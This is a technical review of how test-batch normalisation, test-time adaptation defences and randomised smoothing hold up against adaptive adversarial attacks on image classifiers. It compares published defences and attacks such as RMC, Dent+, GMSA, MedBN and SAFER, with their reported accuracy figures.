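The smoothing theorem assumes that the base classifier is the same for the clean and the attacked image, and the confidence bound assumes that the noisy copies are independent trials. Both assumptions would fail if the network kept recalculating its normalisation statistics from each batch during certification. An attack on the image would then change the classifier, and the prediction on each noisy copy would depend on the other copies in its batch.

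Nandy and colleagues avoid this by freezing the statistics first. The workshop paper computes them from noisy test batches, while the longer paper allows training, validation or test images. If the batch includes the image being certified, or others that an attacker can alter, the clean and attacked images may be passed to different classifiers, a case the theorem does not cover.

The certificate is sound when the normalisation statistics are computed from training images. Nandy and colleagues found almost the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether they used training or test images. But with training images, the frozen statistics are ordinary parameters, so no other test input affects the prediction and the defence has the per-input form F(x; ω). The certificates therefore do not show that normalising with the test batch gives any protection.

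Nandy and colleagues also take the predicted class from the original network, which preserves its accuracy, and use the smoothed network only for certification. An attack within the certified radius may therefore change the predicted class, even though it cannot change the smoothed network's. The guarantee holds only if the user takes the smoothed network's prediction instead, which reduces accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images from about 60% to 50%.

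### Choosing the noise level for each image

Nandy and colleagues get their main results with an addition called Auto-Noise. For each image, it tries eight noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0 with 1,000 noisy copies each, picks the level with the largest radius, and certifies at that level with 100,000 copies. The average certified radius of the adversarially trained network rises from 0.72 to 1.10 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.71 to 1.15 on ImageNet.

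These larger radii are not guaranteed for the whole procedure, because an attack can change which noise level Auto-Noise selects. Suppose smoothing at σ = 1.0 gives "dog" with a radius of 1.2, while smoothing at σ = 0.5 gives "cat" with a radius of 0.6. Auto-Noise returns "dog" with a radius of 1.2. A perturbation of norm 0.4 could reduce the first radius to 0.8 and increase the second to 1.0, and Auto-Noise would then return "cat".

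A valid radius follows from the half-space argument behind the smoothing theorem. Let p_{k,σ}(x) be the probability of class k at noise level σ, and give each class the score

S_k(x) = max_σ σΦ⁻¹(p_{k,σ}(x))

A perturbation δ can change each term, and therefore each score, by at most ‖δ‖. Apart from sampling error, Auto-Noise returns the class A with the highest score. If B has the second highest, the answer cannot change while

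‖δ‖ < (S_A(x) − S_B(x))/2

With a single noise level, this is the radius R of Cohen and colleagues. In the example, it gives (1.2 − 0.6)/2 = 0.3 instead of 1.2.

The correction can reduce the reported radius even when every noise level gives the same class. With 100,000 copies, the upper bound on a rival's score at σ = 0.12 cannot fall below about −0.46, so a reported radius of 2.0 becomes at most (2.0 + 0.46)/2 = 1.23. The defender would also need bounds at all eight levels, taking about eight times as much computation. The fixed-noise results in the table do not have this problem.

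### Does it raise accuracy under attack?

The workshop paper also tested test-batch normalisation without smoothing, on 2,000 ImageNet images. Switching from stored to test-batch statistics raised robust accuracy from 34.2% to 41.1% for a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and from 35.4% to 37.0% for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

These gains may come from a weaker attack. The attacker had the exact network when it used stored statistics, but had only ten stand-in networks when it used test-batch statistics, and averaged the gradients over them (EOT). The stand-ins' statistics came from randomly perturbed test images and may differ considerably from those of a batch full of adversarial examples. An attacker who controls the whole batch does not need stand-ins, because they can calculate the exact statistics and follow the gradient through them.

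### Related defences that do not use the test batch

Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, take the normalisation statistics from a second network, which is trained on a different, larger dataset and then frozen. Both networks process the same input, and the main network's activations are rescaled to match the mean and spread of the second network's. The idea is that an attack aimed at the main network will disturb the second one less.

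| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under five-step attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| Statistics from a second network | 87.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial training | 83.3% | 51.6% |

The defence needs only a quarter of the computation that adversarial training does, but it is much less robust. A five-step attack is also weak, and more steps could lower the 31.5% further. On videos with an adversarial rectangle covering a tenth of the frame, the defence reached 24.4% accuracy, against 13.6% for an adversarially trained model. That model had been trained on small perturbations spread over the whole frame, not on this attack. Lo and Patel describe no random step, and the statistics appear to come from one input at a time, so this is probably neither a stochastic nor a batch-level defence.

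In Random Normalization Aggregation, each layer keeps several kinds of normalisation and picks one at random for every prediction. Some kinds use statistics stored during training, and others compute them from groups of the input's own activations. None of them use other test inputs, so this is a per-input defence even though it includes batch normalisation.

The method relies on adversarial examples transferring poorly between kinds of normalisation. In *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, Dong, Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks kept about 50% accuracy under direct attack, but mostly about 70% when the adversarial examples came from a network with a different kind of normalisation. With four kinds and 20 layers, for example, choosing a kind separately for each layer gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible networks. During training,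 the adversarial examples are generated using one random combination of normalisation layers, and the network learns from them using another. This raised accuracy under a 20-step attack by 8.53 percentage points compared with ordinary adversarial training.

Their theorem gives an upper limit on how often an adversarial example for one network also fools a second, but it does not certify any prediction. An attack can still succeed however many networks are possible, because EOT needs only a sample of them to estimate the gradient.

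### Errors on images the attacker never touched

The Distribution Invading Attack exploits the effect in the four-number example. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who adds some malicious images to a batch of 200. The attacker chooses one benign image and a wrong label for it, then adjusts the malicious images until the shared statistics shift the model's prediction for the benign image towards that label. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's parameters, can see the whole batch, and can give the malicious images any valid pixel values.

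The table shows how often the chosen image received the chosen label when the defender used test-batch normalisation alone. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are corrupted versions of the CIFAR datasets.

| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 80.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 46.8% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 55.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 40 | 92.8% | 100% | – |

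With stored statistics, the success rate of such an attack would be zero beyond the network's ordinary errors.

The attacker can also try to cause as many errors as possible. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the honest ones from 47.8% to 79.0%. The malicious images can look normal. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, 32 of them were enough for a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C.

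Wu and colleagues then tested attackers with less knowledge, using ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise. An attacker who knew the target image but could not see the other benign images used training images in their place. With five malicious images, this reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 64%. The rate fell to 60% if the attacker also did not know which batch the target image would join. With ten malicious images, it was 100% in all three cases. Each of these figures seems to be based on only 25 trials.

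Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80 percentage points with eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues also blended the stored statistics with those of the test batch. With 20 malicious images, giving the stored statistics a weight of 0.6 (ρ = 0.4) cut the success rate against adversarially trained networks to about 20%, while accuracy on corrupted images stayed high. Using only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack shifts the statistics most, reduced the success rate further.

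### Replacing the mean with the median

Median batch normalisation changes the centre that the layer subtracts. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replace the mean with the median η and measure the spread around it:

η = median(z) and s² = mean((z − η)²)

Their theorem is about n numbers, of which an attacker controls m. The attacker can move the mean any distance with a single number. If m is less than n/2, the attacker can move the median only a limited distance, because the median of all n numbers must lie between the smallest and largest honest ones. Statisticians call this a breakdown point of one half.

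Park and colleagues repeated the Distribution Invading Attack with more severe corruption. They also tried a version that measures the spread as the median absolute distance from η.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Attack success, mean | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| Attack success, median centre | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
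| Attack success, median centre and spread | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Error without attack, mean | 14.9% | 40.1% | 66.6% |
| Error without attack, median centre | 15.2% | 40.8% | 69.6% |
| Error without attack, median centre and spread | 18.4% | 46.1% | 85.1% |

Centring on the median stopped most targeted attacks and raised error by at most three percentage points. Using a median for the spread as well cut the network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 33% to 15%, so Park and colleagues used the median only for the centre.

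The median gave less protection when the attacker wanted as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate on honest images under this attack was 22.3% with the median and 31.0% with the mean. Without an attack, the error rate with the median was 15.2%. More malicious images also helped the attacker. With 80 in a batch of 200, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38.3% of the time.

The attacks may not have found the defence's weak points. Park and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that keeps the median of the malicious activations close to that of the honest ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time against a network that also updates γ and β on the test batch, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one provides little evidence of robustness. Gradients may also be a poor guide, because a small change in an activation moves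 the median only if that activation is the median. An attacker could instead target the spread of the activations.

### Why a bounded median is not a certificate

The theorem bounds one number in one layer. Several steps are missing between that bound and a certificate, which would have to show that the predicted class stays the same after every layer.

The limit on the median can be loose. If a share α of the activations is malicious, the attacker can move the median anywhere between two quantiles of the honest activations, (0.5 − α)/(1 − α) and 0.5/(1 − α). With α = 0.2, these are the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles. If the honest activations are normally distributed, the median can then move by up to 0.32 standard deviations in either direction. With α = 0.4, it can move by almost one standard deviation. The attacker can shift the median in many channels at once.

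The theorem also doesn't protect the spread. In the four-number example, the median as Park and colleagues define it is 6 both before and after the attack, but the spread around it rises from 2.45 to 17.15. After normalisation, the honest inputs are therefore seven times closer together than they would be without the attack. The first two become −0.23 and −0.12 instead of −1.63 and −0.82.

The theorem assumes that the attacker cannot change the activations of the honest images. This is true at the first normalisation layer, but the attacker alters the centre and spread used to normalise the batch there, which changes the honest images' activations in every later layer.

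A defender could try to close these gaps by calculating a range for each channel's centre and spread, carrying the ranges through the network, and checking that the top class always scores highest. In a network with dozens of layers, the ranges would probably become too wide to certify anything.

### What can a realistic attacker do?

Operators rarely show one user another user's images, and they don't publish the current weights of a network that keeps adapting. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* therefore assumes that the attacker knows only the original weights and sees only their own images and the network's answers to them. The attacker trains a copy of the network to imitate these answers and uses it to make malicious images. The attacker keeps the features of these images similar to those of clean images so that the damage carries over to other users' images.

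The results depended heavily on the adaptation method. The table shows error rates on other users' CIFAR-10-C images. TENT updates γ and β to make the network more confident on each test batch. CoTTA and ROID are more conservative methods that average the network's weights over time.

| Attack | TENT | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, adapted to these rules | 26.0% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
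| Strongest attack tested on each method | 73.9% | 18.3% | 19.1% |

The paper concludes from these results that the risk may have been overestimated, although TENT remains very vulnerable. On ImageNet-C, the strongest attacks raised the error rates of these three methods by 5.8 to 14.5 percentage points.

These findings do not contradict those of Wu and colleagues, because the two attackers have different targets. Wu and colleagues' attacker knows which image they want misclassified and can tailor the malicious images to it, even without seeing the rest of the batch. The more realistic attacker tries to cause errors on images they have never seen. A service that receives a well-known image, such as a company logo or a widely shared photograph, may therefore be at greater risk than the average error rates suggest. The realistic tests also involve methods that change the network's weights,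 so they do not measure how much of the damage comes from normalisation alone.

### Other countermeasures

A defender can average the statistics over successive batches, so no single batch has much influence. Park and colleagues tested a moving average that gives the current batch a weight of 0.2. With an ordinary mean, targeted attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 11.0% on ImageNet-C. Adding the median reduced these figures to 8.7% and 0.3%. In the same tests, attacks on the blending method of Wu and colleagues succeeded 33.9% and 32.2% of the time.

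A moving average also retains the influence of earlier batches, which an attacker can exploit by putting malicious images in every batch. When the attacker aimed for as many errors as possible on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate with an ordinary mean was 21.7% if only the current batch contained malicious images and 28.8% if every batch did.

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *PTTA*, try to use harmful test samples instead of discarding them. Their method blends these samples, as in mixup, with benign ones that would push the adaptation in the opposite direction. They report better accuracy on several adaptation tasks and on adversarial defence. They call any sample that would harm the adaptation "malicious", whether or not an attacker made it, so good results on such samples need not carry over to an attacker who knows about the blending.

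The surest remedy is to keep other users' images out of the statistics. This is easy when the defender adds the noise, as in randomised smoothing, because the defender can add the same noise to trusted images and calculate the statistics from those. It is harder with unexpected fog or a faulty camera, since there may be no trusted images with the same corruption. The defender could then calculate separate statistics for each user, so that an attacker could affect only their own predictions. But good estimates need many varied images, as Nandy and colleagues point out, and a user who submits one photograph at a time cannot supply them.

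## Do defences that learn from the test batch survive adaptive attacks?

Most defences that learn from the test batch lose their advantage once an attacker accounts for the learning. Two early examples, Runtime Masking and Cleansing (RMC) and Dent, seemed to raise robust accuracy by 20 to 80 percentage points, but adaptive attacks reduced it to near or below that of the unmodified network. Another defence kept a gain of about nine points by retraining the network with secret random numbers, but later experiments suggest that the test batch contributed nothing to this gain.

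### Updating the network before answering

A transductive defence updates the network's learned parameters using the unlabelled test batch, whereas test-batch normalisation alone changes only the mean and spread used for normalisation. The hope is that perturbed images contain information about the attack that was unavailable during original training.

RMC fine-tunes the network separately for each test image. Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, first make adversarial versions of randomly chosen training images and keep the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the enlarged training set has four adversarial images for every clean one. When a test image x̂ arrives, the defender finds its 1,024 nearest neighbours in this set, N′(x̂), by comparing features from a deep layer of the network. The defender then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on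 these neighbours,

min_θ Σ_{(x,y) ∈ N′(x̂)} Loss(θ; x, y)

and classifies x̂ with the new weights. A short round of training on ordinary images follows before the next test image.

The adversarial neighbours are essential. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a car so that the network classifies it as a truck. Its nearest clean neighbours are then mostly trucks, so fine-tuning on them alone would reinforce the error. The enlarged set also contains altered cars, ships and dogs that the network misclassifies as trucks, all with their correct labels. Fine-tuning on this mixture should make the network ignore the misleading patterns.

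RMC randomly chooses which training images to alter and randomly samples neighbours for each fine-tuning step. It processes test images one at a time but keeps the fine-tuned weights, so each prediction depends on the earlier test images. Each prediction takes about one second on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 40 seconds on ImageNet.

Dent, short for "defensive entropy minimization", needs no labelled images at prediction time. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, update the network to make its predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities p_c:

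H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Dent adjusts γ and β, the learned scale and shift in each normalisation layer, to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is lower when a prediction is more confident. For example, a prediction of 60% dog and 40% cat has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% dog and 10% cat has an entropy of 0.33. Dent can also recalculate the normalisation statistics and blur the input.

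The basic version uses the same γ and β for the whole batch. A stronger version, Dent+, gives each image its own values but links the images through its objective. For a batch of b images with predictions p_1, …, p_b and average prediction p̄, it minimises, up to constants,

(1/b) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄)

The second term rewards variety across the batch, which stops the network from confidently giving every image the same label.

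Dent draws no random numbers when it updates the network, and it resets the network after each batch. Its only randomness comes from which images share a batch, so Dent is a borderline stochastic defence. Ten update steps take about 26 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

### Why the early results looked strong

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, RMC raised the accuracy of an ordinary network under PGD from 6.7% to 87.5%. Dent+ raised the accuracy of a strong adversarially trained network from 59.5% to 82.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

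Both groups also tried to break their own defences. Wu, Yuan and Wu let the attacker see the network after it had adapted to all earlier test images, which reduced RMC's accuracy to 14.9%. They considered this attack impractical because the attacker would have to know every earlier input and submit the next one before anybody else did. Wang and colleagues made perturbations for the unmodified network and tested them on Dent. An adversarially trained network kept 50.0% accuracy with Dent and 42.0% without it.

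Wang and colleagues argue that Dent benefits from moving last, because the network changes after the attacker has committed to a perturbation. Moving last cannot hurt an ideal defender, who could always ignore the batch and use the original network. But a real defender doesn't know the true labels and has to minimise a substitute for the error rate, such as entropy. If the attacker can predict the update, they can choose a batch for which minimising the substitute makes the predictions worse.

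### An attack with a training run inside it

In the game that Chen and colleagues define, the attacker perturbs the whole batch before the defender learns from it. The attacker knows the original network F, its labelled training data D, the defender's learning procedure Γ, and the clean test images with their true labels. The defender sees only the perturbed batch U′ and trains an updated network F* = Γ(F, D, U′). The attacker's score is the share of U′ that F* misclassifies.

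In a game with several rounds, the attack is also harder if the attacker cannot see the updated network after each round. Chen and colleagues hide the network in their main experiments.

The attacker has to solve an optimisation problem that contains another one:

max_{U′} Loss_attack(F*, U′), where F* minimises Loss_defence(F; D, U′)

An ordinary attack follows the gradient of a fixed network. When a defence trains on the test batch, every change to the batch also changes the network, so the attacker has to repeat the training to find out how well a new batch works. Calculating a gradient through that training is usually impractical, and the result also depends on the defender's random numbers.

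A simple attack, which Chen and colleagues call the Fixed Point Attack, is to train a network on the current batch, attack that network to get a new batch, and repeat. This can fail by cycling. Suppose the defender always learns one of two networks, A or B. If the defender learns B from a batch that fools A, and A from a batch that fools B, the attack alternates between the two batches and never succeeds. A batch that fools both networks would succeed whichever one the defender learned.

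The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) looks for such a batch. After i rounds, the attacker has simulated the networks F_0, …, F_i and chooses the next batch to maximise one of two objectives:

- GMSA-AVG: (1/(i + 1)) Σ_j Loss(F_j, U′)
- GMSA-MIN: min_j Loss(F_j, U′)

The attacker then simulates the defender's training on this batch and adds the resulting network to the collection. At the end, the attacker submits the batch that did best against the network trained on it.

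The two objectives can rank batches differently. If one batch causes losses of 4 and 0.2 on two networks, and another causes 1.5 on both, GMSA-AVG scores the first batch higher and GMSA-MIN scores the second higher. GMSA-AVG resembles EOT, except that it averages over separately trained networks instead of random draws within one network.

### Accuracy before and after the stronger attack

Chen and colleagues tested RMC and Dent+ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. They also tested two defences of their own. One trains a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), whose features are meant to be the same for the training images and the test batch. The other, transductive adversarial training, repeats adversarial training from scratch whenever a batch arrives.

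The table gives robust accuracy. The GMSA column shows the more successful of that attack's two versions. For Dent+, AutoAttack targeted the defended network directly. For the other defences, it generated adversarial examples against a fixed network, and the attacker then submitted them to the defence.

| Defence and underlying training | Without the defence | With it, AutoAttack | With it, GMSA |
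|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| Dent+, adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 57.3% | 80.1% | 58.5% |
| Dent+, fast adversarial training | 42.4% | 69.7% | 44.3% |
| DANN, ordinary training | 0.0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Transductive adversarial training | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC made the adversarially trained network less robust. Under the GMSA-AVG attack, the network with RMC averaged 38.5% accuracy over five repetitions, compared with 43.6% for the unmodified network. On MNIST, RMC reduced robust accuracy from 87.7% to 58.8%. One likely reason is that the perturbation influences which neighbours the defender trains on.

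RMC with ordinary training classified 97.6% of images correctly under plain PGD, one of the weaker attacks, but only 93.1% of clean images. This was a warning sign, because an attack should not make classification easier. RMC had probably learned to recognise perturbations like those in its enlarged training set, so an attacker can evade it by using different ones.

These results do not fully answer Wu, Yuan and Wu's objection about practicality, because the attacker in the game supplies the whole sequence of test images. On a busy public service, other people's images would also change the network. They tested an extended version, RMC+, against an attacker who knew 30% to 70% of the earlier inputs, and its accuracy was between 43% and 69%. But that attacker did not simulate how RMC+ would adapt to the attacked image, so a stronger attack could lower these figures.

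Against Dent+, PGD on the unmodified network was about as effective as the full GMSA procedure when it was designed to produce confident errors. For each image, Chen and colleagues ran 14 versions of the attack and kept the perturbation that gave a wrong class the highest probability. Minimising entropy then tends to reinforce the error, because it makes the network more certain of whatever it already predicts. Across seven adversarially trained networks, the strongest attack left Dent+ between 0.6 points below and 2.4 points above the unmodified network.

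AutoAttack is poorly suited to this kind of test. Croce and colleagues point out that once it finds an error, it does not try to increase the network's confidence in that error. By default, it also returns the original image if the attack fails or if the network already misclassifies the image, so when the underlying network is fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images passed to the defence are clean.

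DANN is the clearest example of why the attacker needs to consider several networks together. The Fixed Point Attack left it with 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.8% on MNIST. GMSA reduced these to 5.5% and 6.2%.

### Breaking Dent+ by sorting the images

An attacker who can choose the order of the images can make Dent+ worse than no defence. Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 adversarial examples at a time, sorted them by true class, and submitted them in batches of 128, so each full batch contained only about half of the ten classes. On all seven networks, Dent+ was 2.5 to 7.7 points less accurate than the unmodified network.

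The variety term in the objective probably explains this. Suppose a batch contains two pictures of dogs and the network gives each a 90% probability of being a dog and 10% of being a cat. The average entropy and the entropy of the average prediction are both 0.33, so the objective is 0. If the network instead gives one of the dogs a 90% probability of being a cat, the average entropy stays the same, but the entropy of the average prediction rises to 0.69. The objective falls to −0.37, so the update favours mislabelling a dog. Consecutive frames of a video often show the same object, so they could cause the same problem without an attacker.

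### Does secret randomness help?

Transductive adversarial training is the only defence in the table that kept a substantial gain. The attacker trained ten networks, each with different random numbers, and looked for perturbations that fooled all of them. The defender then trained another network with new random numbers. Its robust accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for a single adversarially trained network that the attacker could inspect. On MNIST, the figures were 94.3% and 86.6%.

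In the preprint of their paper, Chen and colleagues compare the defender's random numbers to a private key in a cryptosystem. The comparison is too generous, because the attacker does not need to guess the numbers. It is enough to find a perturbation that works for most of the networks the defender might train. Let F_ω be the network trained with random numbers ω. For an image x with true class y, keeping ω secret reduces the attacker's best success rate from

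E_ω[max_δ 1{F_ω(x + δ) ≠ y}] to max_δ E_ω[1{F_ω(x + δ) ≠ y}]

where 1{·} is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If one perturbation fools nine out of ten possible networks, secrecy protects the image only one time in ten. If every network needs a different perturbation, secrecy protects it almost every time.

The benefit therefore depends on how well adversarial examples transfer between networks trained with different random numbers. DANN also trained a new network from scratch with secret random numbers, yet its accuracy fell to 5.5%. Adversarial examples transferred almost perfectly between DANN networks but less well between adversarially trained ones.

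The gain of nearly nine points may also be an overestimate. The attacker could target the ordinary network directly but had only ten simulated networks to represent the retrained one. With more simulated networks, the attacker could estimate the average success rate more accurately and might find better perturbations.

The test batch may not matter to this defence. Chen and colleagues' description of the experiment suggests that the retrained networks learn only from the training set. If so, this is a per-input defence with one random draw shared by the whole batch.

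In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on the test images as well makes a network more robust. They trained a network on clean and adversarial training images, and on perturbed test images labelled with the network's own predictions. Under the GMSA attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.6% with or without the test images. On MNIST, adding them lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0%.

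Their complete defence can also refuse to classify an image. With this option, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9% when the defence learned from the test images and 72.5% when it didn't. Most of the improvement over 51.6% therefore comes from allowing refusals, and the scoring counts refusing an altered image as a success. GMSA was stronger than AutoAttack only when it used a loss designed for refusals. It left 73.9% accuracy with that loss and 85.3% with an ordinary one, while AutoAttack left 75.6%.

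Retraining for every batch takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' method makes 110 passes through the training set and uses ten-step attacks to generate adversarial examples during training. If the test images contribute nothing to the defence, a defender could train many networks in advance and pick one at random for each batch. Either way, the choice of network stays secret only until an attacker can study its outputs, so the defender should not keep using the same one.

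### Separating randomness from optimisation

Croce and colleagues sometimes fixed a defence's random seed to find out how much of its robustness came from randomness. Of the nine defences they tested, one uses other images in the batch. Mao and colleagues published this defence in 2021. It modifies each image in 40 steps to make the features of randomly transformed copies of the image more similar to one another and less similar to those of other images in the batch. An unchanged network then classifies the modified image.

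Mao and colleagues had tested the defended network on perturbations they made for the unmodified one. Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence and let the attacker alter every image in the batch. To get a usable gradient, they treated the defence's 40 steps as leaving the image unchanged and averaged over 16 random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT).

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
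|---|---|
| Defence, as originally reported | 63.8% |
| Unmodified network | 59.4% |
| Defence, attacked directly | 58.4% |
| Defence, attacked directly with a fixed seed | 56.4% |

With the seed fixed, the defence was three points less robust than the unmodified network, so the optimisation itself seems to have reduced robustness. Randomness recovered two of those points, though averaging over more draws might have reduced this benefit. Prediction took 407 times as long as with the unmodified network.

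Croce and colleagues reduced the batch size from 512 to 50 to fit the test on one graphics processor. This may have weakened the defence, but they reproduced the originally reported accuracy at the smaller size when they used a similar attack. In another test, they kept the other images separate and hidden from the attacker, but the defence was still no more robust than the unmodified network against perturbations made for that network.

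The eight defences that process each image separately did little better. Five of the nine defences, including the one by Mao and colleagues, start from an adversarially trained network, and none of them improved that network's robust accuracy. The nine defences made prediction take between 2 and 518 times as long.

### Newer defences up to 2026

More recent work has focused on models that keep adapting to new conditions, such as a change of camera or artistic style. An attack on these models can affect later predictions as well as current ones. *MedBN*, part of this work, was tested only against the weak adaptive attack described earlier.

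*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) presents SAFER, a method that combines random transformations with information from the whole batch. SAFER makes several randomly altered views of each image, using blurring or another step that removes fine detail in every altered view. It then compares the features of the original and altered views across the batch and gives each view a reliability score based on its average correlation with the others. It drops the view with the lowest score and weights the remaining predictions by their scores.

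When the original scores 0.2 and three altered views score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, SAFER drops the original and weights the others 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The existing adaptation method then uses the combined prediction to update the network, so SAFER's choice of views also affects later predictions.

Koziak and Guo report that SAFER makes several adaptation methods more robust on three image datasets. However, they made the adversarial examples in advance by running PGD on a separate network, without using knowledge of SAFER. RMC and Dent also performed well against attacks that ignored the defence, so SAFER's results do not show how it would fare against an adaptive attack.

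SAFER's design suggests two ways to attack it. Koziak and Guo assume that blurring weakens the perturbation in every altered view, which leaves the original view as the outlier. An attacker could use EOT to find a smooth perturbation that survives the blurring. The views would then agree on the wrong class, and SAFER would treat their agreement as evidence of reliability. The attacker could also perturb only one image in a large batch. The published formula averages the correlations over the batch, so one perturbed image would hardly change the scores, and SAFER might keep that image's original view.

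Attacks have also become more selective. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack on images that carry a chosen trigger pattern and measures how little it changes predictions on other inputs. The experiments cover five adaptation methods, including TENT, with batches of 200 images. These methods were designed to handle changing conditions, not to stop attacks. But a defence such as SAFER that wraps around an adaptation method still lets test inputs update the network, so average accuracy on the batch would not show whether it stops an attack on a few chosen images.

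## Can randomised smoothing be extended to a joint prediction on a batch?

Randomised smoothing extends to a joint prediction on a batch without new mathematics. However, the guarantee weakens as the attacker alters more inputs, and it is useless if the attacker can replace an input entirely. Another method randomly draws the other inputs used for each prediction. Its certificate holds even if the attacker replaces some of these inputs, as long as most draws contain no malicious ones. Smoothing each input separately gives a stronger guarantee than either method unless predicting jointly is considerably more reliable, and nobody appears to have tested whether it is.

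### Adding noise to the whole batch

The defender can treat a batch of n inputs as one long vector and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all of it. For output i, the base classifier f_i receives the whole noisy batch and returns a class for input i. The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, so f_i may recalculate its normalisation statistics from each noisy batch. If f_i returns class A with probability at least p_A > 1/2, prediction i cannot change while

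√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_n‖²) < R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

The limit R applies to the combined change across the batch, so if the attacker alters k inputs equally, each change must stay below R/√k. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 1.16, so each change must stay below 0.29 for k = 16 and 0.12 for k = 100. Per-input smoothing with the same σ and p_A allows changes of up to 1.16 on every input at once.

The theorem has to allow for this loss because it assumes nothing about how f_i uses the batch. In the worst case, f_i is a half-space classifier that gives all k inputs equal weight, so small changes to many inputs push the batch in the same direction. A network that relies on the batch average could behave similarly.

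Joint smoothing needs no more computation than per-input smoothing, because each pass of a noisy batch gives one trial for every output. But if each certificate may fail with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one of 100 is wrong can be as high as 10%. Reducing each failure probability to 0.00001 lowers that limit to 0.1%, but with 100,000 noisy batches it also lowers the largest radius that can be certified from about 3.8σ to 3.7σ.

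Replacing a companion is also a perturbation, but a very large one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If two images typically differ by 0.25 per value, the distance between them is 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9. With 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.9. Certifying a distance of 13.9 with the same number of copies would require σ of at least 3.6, and that much noise would hide almost all of any image's content.

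### Drawing the companions at random

A defender can limit the effect of replacement by leaving most companions out of each prediction. Suppose that a prediction uses the target input and s companions, drawn at random from N others, of which k are malicious. The defender repeats the draw many times and returns the most common class. The attacker knows the procedure but not the draws. The chance that a draw includes at least one malicious companion is

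q = 1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

No published certificate appears to cover companions in a test batch, but one follows from comparing the same draw before and after the attack. If the draw misses all k malicious positions, the classifier receives exactly the same inputs in both cases and gives the same answer. The attack can therefore change the probability of any class by at most q. It can lower the top class by q and raise the runner-up by q, so the prediction holds if

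p_A − p_B > 2q

For N = 99 and s = 10, q is about 0.10 with one malicious companion and 0.42 with five. If the defender knows only p_A, and therefore assumes p_B = 1 − p_A, the top class needs a probability above 0.60 with one malicious companion and above 0.92 with five. The certificate holds for any choice of malicious companions, but only if the other N − s inputs have no effect on the prediction, so the classifier cannot, for example, use normalisation statistics from the full batch.

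In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) had already proved the formula for pixels. Their classifier labels an image from a few randomly chosen pixels, and the attacker can change some number of pixels arbitrarily. On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels visible, the classifier was about 97% accurate, and they certified more than half of the images against any change to eight pixels. For eight changed pixels, the formula gives a q of about 0.38, so the top class must win at least 88% of the draws. With only five pixels visible, accuracy fell to about 32%.

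The number of companions involves the same trade-off. With ten companions drawn from a pool of 99, q exceeds one half once seven inputs in the pool are malicious, so no certificate is possible even if every draw gives the same class. With five companions, the limit rises from six malicious inputs to twelve, but each prediction is based on less information.

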